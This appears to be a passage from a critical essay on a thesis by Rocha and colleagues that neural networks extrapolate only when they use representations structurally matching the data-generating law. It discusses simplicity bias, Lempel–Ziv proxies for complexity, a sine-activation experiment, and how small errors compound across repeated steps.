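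Such studies use substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity, often one based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which looks for repeated patterns in the string of outputs and can miss a short rule that produces no obvious repetition. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, but an ordinary compression method treats them as random. For strings of only 128 bits, the choice of programming language may also affect Kolmogorov complexity as much as the differences between the strings do.

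The relation between probability and complexity also implies only that complicated functions are rare, so a simple function may be rare too. "Output 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd" is a very short rule, yet ordinary networks have well-known difficulty learning it from examples.

Neural networks are biased towards functions that are simple to build from their own units, and they can have this bias and still fail outside the training range. For a ReLU network, a parabola that turns into a straight line beyond the data is a simple function, because continuing in a straight line requires no further bends. Written as a formula, the same function is more complicated than x^2.

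### Does the representation have to be exact?

Rocha and colleagues argue that a system generalises outside its training distribution only if it uses a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data, meaning that their parts and operations correspond for every allowed input. Computing x^2 with ordinary computer arithmetic meets this condition despite rounding, but approximating it with a chain of straight segments doesn't, however small the errors on the data. The condition applies only to the representation used for predictions, so a system may still find that representation by gradient descent.

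One of their experiments supports the practical side of this view. The target was sin(x^2 + y^2), with training points between 1 and 2.2 from the origin and test points out to 4. A network with sine activations had a training loss 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's, but the setting that fitted best was among the worst outside the training range. A search through formulas, scored by a two-part code, recovered the target exactly, but it depended on someone supplying the right operations. Without sine, it returned a wrong formula, though because the data had no noise, the training error of 0.022 showed that something was missing.

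Rocha and colleagues also claim that networks fail on laws they can't represent and that "success returns the moment" a law falls within what they can represent. The evidence doesn't support the second claim. An LSTM can represent exact counting, and small ReLU networks can represent the identity function, but training often produces networks that compute something else. Being able to represent a law exactly is therefore at most a necessary condition for success.

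Whether training needs to prefer the short law depends on how accurate the predictions must be. Rocha and colleagues say their thesis is not a theorem and could be refuted by a fitted approximation that agrees exactly with a law on test inputs chosen to expose any difference. Hardly any approximation could meet that standard, because exact agreement everywhere would make it equivalent to the law. The standard also excludes many predictions that are good enough to use. Their own GELU network followed x^2 tolerably well on a test range twice as wide as the training range.

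The straight-line fit to planetary periods matters more, because it predicted the periods of distant planets well even though its exponents were slightly off. Rocha and colleagues could reasonably reply that the formula has the right structure and only its coefficients are approximate. But that reply makes the right form the requirement, and the necessary precision then depends on the law. Newton's law of gravitation is harder to reconcile with this requirement, because it works well for spacecraft even though its structure differs from that of general relativity, which is more accurate.

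Small errors matter more when a model applies a rule repeatedly, because the error from an approximate step passes through every later one. An exact step adds no error. If each step adds an error of 0.0001, the total grows to about 100 after 20 steps when each step doubles the errors it receives, but stays below 0.0002 when each step halves them. Errors can also grow exponentially when several bodies orbit one another, and then even the exact law gives poor long-range predictions unless the starting positions and velocities are extremely accurate.
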